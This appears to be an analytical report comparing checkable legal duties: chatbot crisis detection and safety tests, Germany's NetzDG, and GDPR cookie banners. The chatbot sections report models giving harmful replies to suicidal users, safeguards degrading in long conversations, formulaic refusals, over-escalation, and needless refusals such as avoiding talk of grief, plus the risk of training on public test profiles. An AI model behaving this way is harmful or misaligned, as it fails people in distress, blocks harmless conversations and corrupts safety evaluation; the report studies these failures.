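Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, compared a filter from Verily, a health-technology company where most of the researchers work, with two general safety filters, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA. They used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them describing a crisis, and two clinicians labelled the messages. The researchers then repeated the test on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset.

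| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily messages | Specificity, Verily messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA messages | Specificity, NVIDIA messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of messages. Verily's definition of a crisis includes neglect and psychosis, which OpenAI's filter isn't designed to detect. OpenAI's filter caught 67.5% of the suicide messages. NVIDIA had trained its filter on some of the messages in its own dataset, which may have raised the filter's score on that dataset.

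About 91% of Verily's crisis messages stated the danger directly, so a filter could miss every indirect one and still catch about 91% of the messages. Verily's filter missed only nine messages, so it caught most of the 80 or so indirect ones. That is encouraging, but all the messages were in English and none came from a longer conversation.

Even this filter would raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 0.5% of messages involved a crisis, 38% of the filter's flags would be correct with the accuracy measured on Verily's messages, and 3% with the accuracy measured on NVIDIA's. OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, only about 6% of flags would be correct even with the accuracy measured on Verily's messages. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people need to review the flags.

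Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models' replies instead of filters. They took 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets and had five models answer each one three times, with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models, then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped write. For messages about suicidal thoughts, the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast. For messages about self-harm, it ranged from 1.2% to 17.5%.

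All five models struggled with indirect messages and with requests for information that could be dangerous in context. GPT-4o mini, for example, answered a message about a farewell letter with advice on leaving a job. Models sometimes gave harmful answers even to messages that they could correctly label as a crisis, so better detection alone would not have prevented every harmful answer.

GPT-4o mini also often apologised, declined to help and suggested seeing a mental health professional. About 27% of its replies to suicidal messages received middling scores, which the researchers attribute to formulaic replies like these. Such a reply might satisfy a duty to refer users to help while doing little for the person who receives it. The scores are approximate, though, because GPT-4o mini's scores came within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts came within one point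 of each other 95% of the time. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of how the newest chatbots perform.

### Tests on whole conversations

Testing behaviour across a conversation has become fairly cheap. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test from Spring Health, a mental-health company. One language model plays users based on 100 profiles and has two conversations of up to 30 turns per profile with the chatbot. Another model judges whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and respected the limits of AI. In May 2026, a full test of one company's model cost about $220.

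The test's low cost weakens the argument that regulators can afford to check only notices. But the test covers only the model's text, not pop-ups or help from human staff. It works only in English, and because the profiles are public, a company could train its model to do well on them.

The test's reliability also depends on its judge's accuracy. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the test using 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six clinicians took part, and three rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the main automated judge scored 0.81 with their consensus. Four judge models caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that clinicians rated as having a high potential for harm.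 These figures don't measure how safe the chatbots were.

The simulated users were less convincing, since clinicians' ratings of how openly they disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots respond to people who only hint at such thoughts.

The judge's ratings suggest that the chatbot was better at referring users to help than at understanding their situation. The judge found a high potential for harm in half of the conversations because the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. It cited the lack of a specific, valid round-the-clock crisis service in only 12%. A duty to show a helpline number would therefore address the less common failure.

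### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training might degrade as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. *TherapyProbe* describes a related pattern called "crisis fatigue", in which a chatbot treats worsening distress as routine after the user has mentioned it several times.

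Developers report progress since then. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In May 2026, it announced that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the warning signs were spread across separate chats. For the separate chats, a model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use later. This requires OpenAI to keep sensitive information about users, which it says it does only for a limited time.

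OpenAI doesn't say whether the 50% is relative or in percentage points. If 40% of responses were safe before, the new figure could be 60% or 90%. Neither increase is possible from 95%, so the May test was probably harder than the October one. The two announcements therefore don't show a clear trend.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn test scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The improvement is probably real, but the scores depend on who designs the test. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models on 17 scenarios about people caring for relatives, some with over 20 turns. Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on crisis detection, at only 44.8%, and the lowest score was 11.8%. That test is small and includes deliberately masked signals, and Madad works for a company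 that makes AI for carers.

Madad concludes that products need fixed rules for sending users to crisis services because the models are too unreliable. This is a good argument for keeping a visible safeguard as a backup. But something has to trigger a fixed rule, and a keyword list would probably miss a disguised sign of crisis that the model missed.

### Unneeded escalation

Chatbots can also overestimate how much danger people are in. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, wrote 112 cases with the help of a language model, ranging from people who needed routine care to people who needed help immediately. Each chatbot received one message per case and rated its urgency. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), the chatbots underrated the urgency and recommended help within 24 to 48 hours. Of their 786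 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent, and they overrated more than half of the routine cases.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate urgency more. Newer models recognised a larger share of emergencies in two of four model families, a smaller share in one and the same share in the other. Some of the apparent errors may reflect real ambiguity, because pairs of clinicians agreed on only 63% of ratings. The messages were also unusually complete, typically over 500 words long, so the chatbots didn't have to ask for missing information.

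Companies may be able to reduce this trade-off. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted how each chatbot's ratings translated into the four urgency levels, accuracy improved without more missed emergencies. A company has a reason to make this adjustment only if needless escalation harms the company. If a law penalizes missed referrals but not unneeded ones, lowering the referral threshold is easier than adjusting the ratings.

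In the base-rate example, raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% while lowering specificity from 99% to 97% would catch 225 more people at risk and wrongly flag 19,970 more users, about 89 for each extra person caught. That is probably worthwhile if flagged users only see a helpline notice. It is much less worthwhile if the chatbot ends the conversation, because people who only wanted to vent may learn to hide their distress.

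## Germany's fines for leaving illegal posts online

Social networks can make much the same two errors as a chatbot's crisis detector, which can miss real dangers or raise false alarms. From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) penalized the first error by threatening large networks with fines of up to €50 million if their handling of complaints left illegal posts online. Critics predicted over-removal, meaning that networks would also delete lawful posts to avoid fines. Supporters expected less hate speech.

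The government turned to fines because the networks' promises had not worked. In 2015, Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete the illegal ones. Jugendschutz.net, a youth-protection body, tested this in 2016 and 2017 by reporting criminal posts as an ordinary user would. According to a federal government evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2020), YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Nearly all the posts came down once jugendschutz.net reported them again under its own name, so the networks could evidently recognise illegal posts even when they had not acted on an ordinary user's report.

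### What the Act required

The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) covered for-profit platforms where users share any kind of content with the public. It excluded news sites and messaging services, and its main duties applied only to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. The act listed existing crimes and created no new speech offences. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, counts 22 crimes on the list, including incitement to hatred, defamation, threats and the use of Nazi symbols.

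Networks had to act on complaints but didn't have to search for illegal posts. They had 24 hours to remove or block a reported post if it was "manifestly unlawful" and generally seven days if it was less obviously illegal. They could take longer if a post's legality depended on disputed facts, such as whether an accusation was true. They could also refer a hard case to a recognised self-regulation body and accept its decision. This option wasn't available at first, because in May 2019 the authorities were still examining the first application to run such a body.

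The Act also regulated how networks handled complaints. Networks had to tell both the complainant and the author of the post what they had decided and why. Managers had to check complaint handling every month, and networks had to offer moderators training, held in German, at least twice a year. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report every six months with the number of complaints and removals and how long the removals took.

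The NetzDG set a maximum fine of €5 million for most breaches. ARTICLE 19 (2017), a free-expression organisation, noted that German rules on regulatory offences allow the authorities to multiply this maximum by ten. The offences listed in the Act included missing or faulty complaint procedures, incomplete reports and failure to correct organisational problems. They did not include leaving up a single illegal post or deleting a lawful one. The Act therefore mainly imposed procedural duties, although a procedure counted as adequate only if it got illegal posts removed on time.

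The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced most of the NetzDG. It began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024, and Germany repealed most of its own law that May. The EU law has no fixed 24-hour limit. It requires platforms to explain their deletions and let users appeal, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *1 Jahr DSA* (2025), a briefing by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, describes 231 illegal posts that the group found on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms between April 2024 and March 2025. HateAid complains that illegal posts often stay up too long, or permanently, even after users report them. The briefing shows that the problem persists, but not whether it is better or worse than under the NetzDG.

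### When deleting is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a moderator thinks there is a chance *q* that a reported post is illegal. If the network leaves the post up and it is illegal, the network expects to pay a penalty *P*. If the network deletes the post and it is lawful, the network bears a cost *C*, such as an annoyed user or a lawsuit to restore the post. Leaving the post up costs qP on average, and deleting it costs (1 − q)C. Deleting is therefore cheaper when

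q > C/(P + C).

With the invented values P = 100 and C = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. If 1,000 reported posts each have a 10% chance of being illegal, the network deletes them all, including about 900 lawful ones. Critics were worried about this kind of over-deletion.

The network could instead pay someone to review each post. Deleting a post unread costs it 4.5 on average (0.9 × 5), so it will pay up to 4.5 for a review that gives the right answer. If a wrongful deletion cost the network 20, it would pay up to 10, the expected penalty for leaving the post up. A network that loses little by deleting lawful posts therefore has little reason to get better at telling them apart from illegal ones. The author and readers of a deleted post bear most of the loss, and the NetzDG did not make the network pay for it.

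The argument is much weaker if the law doesn't punish single errors. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the NetzDG, could impose a fine over unremoved posts only if they pointed to a systemic failure. Its president told a parliamentary committee that the fine is for breaching the network's organisational duties, not for the individual case (Friehe, 2019, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung am 15. Mai 2019 zum Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*). The office also needed a court to rule that the posts were illegal before it could base a fine on them.

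One missed post then matters only because it makes a finding of systemic failure slightly more likely. If it raises the chance of a €50 million fine by one in a million, the expected penalty is €50. The table keeps C at 5 and shows what happens to the threshold as the expected penalty shrinks:

| Expected penalty for one missed post (P) | Network deletes if the chance of illegality exceeds |
|---|---|
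| 100 | 5% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 83% |

The network leaves up posts that are probably illegal if the penalty is low enough. But a fine for systemic failure still leaves some pressure to delete, because moderators follow written rules. Under a rule such as "leave it up if in doubt", they repeatedly leave up illegal posts, which is the kind of pattern the office looked for. A cautious legal department might therefore write strict rules even though no single post was likely to cost the company anything.

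### How the networks complied

Networks usually checked a reported post against their own rules first. According to *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024), they could delete a post worldwide if it broke those rules. They assessed only the remaining posts under German criminal law and blocked the illegal ones in Germany.

This order is convenient because a moderator can apply a company's hate-speech policy without knowing German law, whereas deciding whether a remark is a criminal insult takes legal knowledge and an understanding of the context. But a network that deletes a post under its house rules never has to decide whether the post was illegal. House rules also tend to ban more than the law does, so networks would delete some lawful posts even without the threat of a fine.

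The networks had more freedom to design their complaint forms. Twitter added a NetzDG option to its normal reporting menu for users in Germany. Anyone who chose it had to pick the section of the criminal code that the post violated and then sign a statement acknowledging that wrongful reports break Twitter's rules. Andres and Slivko (2021) suggest in *Combating Online Hate Speech* that these steps may have put people off completing their reports. Facebook's NetzDG form was hard to find and separate from the ordinary button for flagging posts. Many users who wanted to report illegal posts used the ordinary button instead.

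In their first reports, which covered January to June 2018, Facebook said it had removed 21.2% of the posts reported under the Act, and Twitter 10.8%. Twitter's rate was similar over the whole year, for which Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite close to 500,000 reports and at least 50,000 removed tweets. These rates don't look like mass deletion. If Twitter deleted every post it thought had more than a 5% chance of being illegal, it must have judged almost nine in ten reported posts to be below that level. That is possible, because people report posts they merely dislike, but a higher threshold seems more likely.

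However, the removal rate doesn't measure accuracy. If 100 of 1,000 reported posts are illegal, a network that removes those 100 has a removal rate of 10%, but so does one that removes 100 lawful posts and keeps all the illegal ones. (Similarly, the total number of crisis alerts from a chatbot doesn't show how many were correct.) Comparing the two companies could also mislead, because their forms probably attracted different complaints. Heldt concludes that the reports contain too little real information to justify basing changes to the law on them.

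In July 2019, the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over flaws in its first report, not for failing to remove illegal posts. According to Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, the company had listed only a fraction of the complaints about illegal content because it left out those made through the ordinary flagging button. The office spotted the gap partly by comparing the report with figures Facebook published about its community standards. It also found that Facebook had described its complaint handling too vaguely and hadn't shown whether complainants learned the reasons for its decisions.

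The office's other cases followed a similar pattern. In May 2019, Friehe reported that the office had proceedings against four networks over their published reports and had objected to four networks' complaint forms. It was also pursuing several companies, including six US networks, for failing to name a contact person in Germany. Its five possible cases of systemic failure were all at an early stage. Andres and Slivko write that the only fine in legal force by September 2021 was €5 million against Facebook for a faulty report. That figure probably includes the €2 million from 2019.

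Systemic failure was harder to prove than an incomplete report. The office had to collect complaints from users, judge each post and persuade a court that the posts were illegal, whereas it needed only documents to show that a report was incomplete. It hadn't given up on systemic-failure cases, and in January 2019 it hired an outside company to monitor how networks handled complaints. But for nearly four years, the fines that companies had to pay were for paperwork violations.

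Two of the four networks improved their next reports after the office wrote to them. This fits the weak version of the hypothesis, that companies fix what the authorities check. Facebook is a partial exception, because it did a poor job even of the visible duty. It had a complaint form, but few people who wanted to complain could find it.

### Whether networks deleted too many lawful posts

Evidence of over-removal comes from *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression. Researchers collected about 1.28 million comments from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels, 20 each in France, Germany and Sweden. They recorded which comments disappeared over two weeks in June and July 2023, when the NetzDG still applied. Legal experts then judged whether the deleted comments were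 illegal under the relevant country's law.

Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were lawful, with the highest shares in Germany. More than half of the deleted comments were ordinary expressions of opinion with no insult or hate speech. The last column of this table combines the first two to estimate how many lawful comments disappeared:

| Platform and country | Share of comments deleted | Lawful share of deleted comments | Lawful deletions per 10,000 comments |
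|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 58 |
| Facebook, Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 44 |
| Facebook, France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 110 |
| YouTube, Germany | 11.46% | 98.9% | 1,133 |
| YouTube, Sweden | 4.07% | 94.6% | 385 |
| YouTube, France | 7.23% | 87.5% | 633 |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that the high German figures could reflect the NetzDG's heavy fines. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a comment was deleted by the user who wrote it, the owner of the page or channel, or a moderator at the platform. Only the platform risked a fine under the NetzDG, so a politician who deletes critical comments from a Facebook page isn't doing so to avoid one. With only 20 pages and channels per country, a few strict owners could have a large effect on the German figures.

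The report cites company data showing that Meta, Facebook's owner, found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. This suggests that Facebook deletes many comments, but it doesn't show who deleted the ones in the study. It also weakens the link between the deletions and the NetzDG, which didn't require networks to act until they received a complaint. Facebook might have deleted posts early to avoid complaints, but it also had commercial reasons to keep its pages free of spam and abuse.

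The comparison with Sweden gives the over-removal claim some support. Sweden had no equivalent of the NetzDG, and both the deletion rates and the shares of deleted comments that were lawful were lower there. German criminal law also bans some things that Swedish law allows, such as displaying certain political symbols, so if moderators in both countries had deleted identical comments, the lawful share should have been lower in Germany.

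But the share of deleted comments that were lawful also depends on what people write. If the NetzDG discouraged Germans from posting illegal comments, moderators would have had fewer of those to delete, and the lawful share would have risen even if moderators deleted no extra lawful comments. France also makes the law's effect harder to judge, because lawful comments on Facebook disappeared almost twice as often there as in Germany.

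An earlier Danish study, which the think tank also describes, is the best reason for caution. In 2020, researchers looked at comments on five Danish media pages on Facebook. About 6.2% disappeared, and only 1.1% of those were illegal. The lawful share was 98.9%, the same as on German YouTube, although Denmark had no NetzDG. Because most comments are lawful, most deleted comments are probably lawful too wherever moderators enforce house rules.

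To isolate the law's effect, researchers would need to know how many lawful posts the networks deleted before 2018, and nobody seems to have measured this. Jugendschutz.net's tests come closest, but they used only criminal posts, so they could detect missed posts but not wrongful deletions. Andres and Slivko note that even the government's evaluation lacked the data to judge the quality of the networks' decisions. Researchers could have run a better test at little expense by reporting a few hundred lawful but offensive posts before the law took effect and a matching set afterwards, then comparing how many the networks removed.

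Experts have therefore drawn different conclusions. Heldt thinks the feared over-removal "doesn't seem to have materialised" in the takedown numbers, though she considers those numbers a poor source. *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?* (Alkiviadou, 2025) argues that both the NetzDG and the EU law endanger free expression by handing decisions about speech to private companies. Jiménez Durán and colleagues mention that Germany fell from third to seventeenth between 2016 and 2020 in an expert-rated index of free expression. They say it is unclear whether the NetzDG caused the fall, and the experts may have marked Germany down because they had heard criticism of the law.

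Social networks clearly often delete lawful posts, but the share of those deletions caused by the German fines is unknown. The low removal rates in the networks' reports suggest that the share was modest among posts that users reported under the Act. The fines may also have led networks to tighten their own rules or filter more posts automatically, but neither change would show up in those reports.

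### Whether hate speech fell

Two studies used Twitter data to test whether the law reduced hate speech. Both compared a group the law should have affected strongly with one it should have affected less, before and after the law took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the law.

Andres and Slivko compared Germany with Austria. They drew random samples of Twitter users who followed the Alternative for Germany (AfD) or Austria's Freedom Party, two right-wing populist parties, and kept the 1,337 whose location they could establish. Users outside Germany formed the comparison group. They then collected about 160,000 of these users' tweets on migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019. Perspective, a Google tool, scored each tweet from 0 to 1 on measures such as toxicity, insults and attacks on someone's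 identity.

Relative to the comparison group, toxicity scores in Germany fell by 0.02, from an average of about 0.45 before the law, and scores for identity attacks fell by 0.03. The number of hateful tweets fell by around 10% on most measures, which meant about one fewer identity attack per user per month, out of roughly nine. Threats didn't change significantly. Tweets on other subjects didn't become less hateful, which suggests that the law mainly affected the topics it was meant to affect.

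The result depends on Austria being a good comparison. Average toxicity fell from 0.45 to 0.42 in Germany but rose from 0.40 to 0.43 among the Austrian comparison users, so part of the estimated effect comes from the increase in Austria. The Freedom Party joined Austria's government in December 2017, just before the German fines began, and this may have changed how its followers tweeted. Andres and Slivko controlled for elections and terrorist attacks on particular days, but that wouldn't capture a lasting political change.

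Jiménez Durán and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing users within Germany's Twitter debate. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee" and compared users whose earlier tweets had been especially toxic with everyone else. After the law, the toxicity of the first group's tweets fell by 0.073 relative to other users' tweets, or about 19% of the average. When they looked at AfD followers instead, the drop was only about 5%.

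The 5% figure is probably the safer one. The researchers picked the toxic users for their high scores before the law. Some of these people would have tweeted less angrily later anyway, because unusually high scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average. Selecting people by the party they follow largely avoids this problem. When Andres and Slivko tracked the most hateful users separately in each country, severe toxicity also fell among those in Austria in the last three quarters, though by less. They interpret this as the German law's influence spreading across the border, but a drift back towards the average could produce the same result.

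Both studies are also limited as evidence about over-removal, because the researchers could see only tweets that were still online when they collected the data. If Twitter had deleted a rude but lawful tweet, the remaining tweets would have looked less toxic, and this would have counted as an improvement. Andres and Slivko argue that Twitter probably didn't over-delete, because tweets on other subjects hardly changed. This is weak evidence, since nervous moderators would be most likely to delete lawful tweets about migration and religion.

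But deletion may not be the main reason for the fall. Andres and Slivko found that moderately hateful tweets became milder, while the number of extremely hateful tweets barely changed. They conclude that users mostly adapted their language. People who expect a complaint may choose their words more carefully. German users were also no more likely than the comparison group to stop appearing in the sample after the law (20% versus 24%). If the most hateful tweets stayed up, the law may have had the least effect on the posts most likely to be criminal.

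### Whether attacks on refugees fell

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also studied violence, using data on 10,080 incidents against refugees in Germany, mostly damage to refugee housing but also assaults and arson. They compared 4,466 municipalities by how many residents followed the AfD's Facebook page before the law. If online hate contributes to attacks, a law that reduces it should reduce attacks most where more people had been reading it.

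Before the law, trends in incidents were similar across municipalities with different numbers of AfD followers. Afterwards, incidents fell by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation in followers per resident. The estimate controls for election results, general Facebook use and internet access. Places with more AfD *voters* had a relative increase in attacks after the law, so a general calming of right-wing areas is unlikely to explain the result.

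The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise group attacks online. This finding is shaky because the researchers could establish the number of attackers in only 9% of incidents. In a separate survey, attitudes towards refugees didn't improve more among social media users than among other people, so the law seems to have made attacks less likely without changing people's views.

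As a further check, the researchers built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries that closely matched Germany's hate-crime rate before the law. From 2018 to 2020, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than the synthetic Germany. Lithuania makes up 55% of the average, which is a little worrying, but the result was similar without it. Homicides, which the NetzDG shouldn't have affected, showed no comparable fall.

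Neither estimate is conclusive. The fall in attacks began in the last quarter of 2017, when the law was in force but the fines were not. Companies may have prepared early, or something else may have changed at the same time. The size of the national effect also depends on how well other countries' police record hate crimes. Still, the two methods use different data and both suggest a reduction in violence, so a small reduction is more likely than not. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, draw a firmer conclusion and support moderation rules based on existing law. They acknowledge that deleting posts can distort debate, and suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead.

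### What a fall in harm means for the hypothesis

If harm did fall, the NetzDG is a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, in which checkable duties make the underlying problem worse. It also fits poorly with the weak version, because Germany fined a company only for faulty reporting, yet hate speech and attacks seem to have declined slightly. The threat of a much larger fine for systemic failure may have been enough to change how networks behaved, even though the office never imposed one during the years these studies cover.

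The result offers only limited reassurance about chatbots. Deleting a post directly removes at least some of the harm, so in the multitask model's terms, the checked task and the useful task were almost the same. But adding a helpline notice leaves the chatbot's own replies unchanged. The networks did poorly on the NetzDG duties that most resemble a helpline notice, which are the complaint form and the half-yearly report. Facebook's form was hard to find, Twitter's was tedious, and the reports contained little information about the quality of decisions.

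Much of the improvement may also have come from users toning down their posts. A chatbot law can't work this way, because the harmful replies come from the company's own model. The company has to change the model or restrict the topics it responds to.

Restricting a chatbot can block harmless conversations, much as over-removal deletes legal posts, but it would be harder to detect. Researchers who saved a copy of a deleted Facebook comment can ask a lawyer whether it was legal, while only the user and the company know that a chatbot refused to talk about grief because the word "death" appeared.

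## European consent rules and the cookie banner

A cookie is a small text file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies are essential, such as those that record what is in a shopping basket. Others let advertising companies follow people from site to site and build profiles of them. European law requires websites to get consent for tracking cookies, and most do so through a banner.

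### How a duty to get consent became a banner

*Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) traces the banner to the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Two years earlier, a Dutch member of the European Parliament had proposed banning cookies unless users consented first. Advertisers lobbied to "save the cookies", and the final directive only required websites to inform users and let them refuse.

A 2009 amendment required consent for cookies, though an official addendum described this as the existing right to refuse them. In 2010 and 2011, a group of national data protection regulators read the amendment more strictly and concluded that users had to agree before a site stored a cookie. EU countries then passed differing laws, and the advertising industry settled on one approach for all of them. Websites would show a prominent notice, link to a cookie policy, offer some way to control cookies and treat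 staying on the site as consent.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The GDPR also introduced fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's annual revenue (Kretschmer, Pennekamp and Wehrle, 2021, *Cookie Banners and Privacy Policies*).

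The GDPR's fines may have mattered more than its definition of consent. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues point out in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025) that the EU's highest court later interpreted the older definition just as strictly, so websites' obligations had hardly changed. They think companies rushed to install banners because they feared harsh penalties.

Neither law requires a banner, and a website that sets only essential cookies doesn't have to ask for consent. To track visitors, the site's operator has to ask them before it starts, name every company that will process the data and be able to prove later that each visitor agreed. A pop-up that records visitors' answers is the obvious way to do all this.

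Most websites with a banner get it from a vendor's tool called a *consent management platform*. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how these tools work. When someone opens a page, the tool looks for an earlier choice stored in the browser. If it finds none, it shows the banner, records the visitor's choice and passes it to connected advertising systems. A tracker that the website owner never connected won't receive that choice, so a site with a flawless banner can still track people who refuse.

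The 2025 study by Nouwens and colleagues describes what cookie banner vendors sell. CookieYes has a free version, while Usercentrics charges at least €50 a month. The larger vendors also scan websites for trackers and provide analytics. Many websites earn more when visitors accept tracking, so vendors have a reason to compete on acceptance rates. Some advertise their ability to maximise consent and let website owners test which design persuades the most people to agree. Earlier research cited in the study found that vendors' default designs often left out the reject button or made it less prominent, and that many tools scanned for new trackers only once a month. A tracker added just after a scan could run for weeks without consent.

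### Whether banners let people refuse

In 2020, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five leading cookie-consent platforms. Only 11.8% met the minimal requirements the researchers derived from European law. More than half had pre-ticked options, and about a third treated an action such as scrolling or closing the pop-up as consent.

The researchers then used a browser plug-in to show eight banner designs to 40 people. Removing the reject button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the page or sat at its edge made no difference. The sample was small, but three later studies cited in the 2025 paper also found that hiding the reject button raised consent, by 13 to 30 points.

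The 2025 study covered 254,148 websites in 31 European countries, and 67% of them had a banner. To pass the researchers' test, a banner had to make accepting and rejecting equally easy and prominent on the first screen. It also had to let visitors choose between purposes, with no optional purpose ticked in advance. Only 15% of banners passed, with national rates ranging from 3% in Slovenia to 28% in Spain. The most common fault was a missing reject button. On the first screen, 88% of banners let visitors accept, but only 45% let them reject.

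The difference between 11.8% and 15% is weak evidence of progress, because the two studies covered different websites and used different tests. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) measured change better by following the same websites over time, replaying archived copies of 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout 2018 to 2024. The share offering both an accept and a reject button rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. The method detected only 53% of the banners found by hand, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the improvement is too large to be explained by measurement error.

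### Whether refusing stops the tracking

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) tested which cookies websites set before and after a visitor responds to the banner. Its crawler visited more than 85,000 websites popular in the EU and UK, read each banner with a language model, pressed the buttons and classified the cookies that the site set. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set advertising or analytics cookies after the crawler pressed it. Of all sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the crawler pressed any button.

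The researchers checked 500 sites by hand and found that about 9% of the ignored refusals flagged by the crawler were false alarms. Removing that proportion would lower the 65.4% to about 59%. But the crawler also missed over a third of the real cases, so the true figure could well be higher.

Only 5,616 of the 48,843 sites with a banner, or about 11%, had a reject button and set no detectable tracking cookies after the crawler pressed it. This isn't a compliance rate, since some of the other sites didn't track anyone. Still, it suggests that visitors could seldom rely on a banner to refuse tracking.

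The most popular websites had better banners but ignored refusals more often:

| Website's popularity rank | Tracks visitors but has no banner | Banner has no reject button | Sets tracking cookies after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24.4% | 54.6% | 70.1% |
| Up to 10,000 | 34.4% | 57.6% | 64.2% |
| Up to 100,000 | 49.2% | 63.8% | 56.1% |
| Up to 500,000 | 55.8% | 63.8% | 57.2% |

Bouhoula and colleagues conclude that popular sites keep up a façade of compliance while collecting more data. Proxy compliance would produce this pattern, since popular sites are the most exposed to regulators and complaints. The extra collection may also be accidental, because popular sites probably use more advertising partners and so have more chances to leave a tracker unconnected to the banner. The researchers blame a mixture of ignorance and malice.

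The advertising industry has its own framework for passing visitors' choices to other companies, but using it didn't seem to help. Among sites that used it and had a reject button, 81.9% set tracking cookies after a refusal.

A banner can also look fair while the rest of the consent process is not. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026) examined 14,000 websites from the EU, the US and global rankings. Sites often made it hard to withdraw consent later, and those that did set 25% more cookies on average. Some sites charged users for refusing, including one German site that asked for €4. The paper argues that manipulation has shifted to these subtler methods as regulators have paid more attention to banners. That is plausible, but the study measured the sites only once, so it can't establish a change over time.

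### Whether tracking fell

Kretschmer and colleagues reviewed research published between 2018 and early 2021 and found no strong evidence that the GDPR had reduced tracking overall, although they linked it to an increase of nearly 40% in cookie notices. They also called for standard ways of measuring tracking, because the existing studies were hard to compare.

Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, found a more encouraging result. In January 2025, they visited globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to known trackers, without clicking on any banner. The 420 sites that loaded properly in every country made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when visited from Germany and Spain, compared with 9.7 from the other eight countries. The average was lowest in Germany, at 4.2, and highest in the US, at 11.7.

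Because the websites and software were the same everywhere, the difference almost certainly comes from how sites treat visitors from each country. The study can't separate the effect of having the law from the effect of enforcing it, because Germany and Spain were the only EU countries in it and also the only countries in it that the researchers classed as having high enforcement. Adding EU countries with little enforcement, such as Lithuania or Bulgaria, would have helped separate the two effects.

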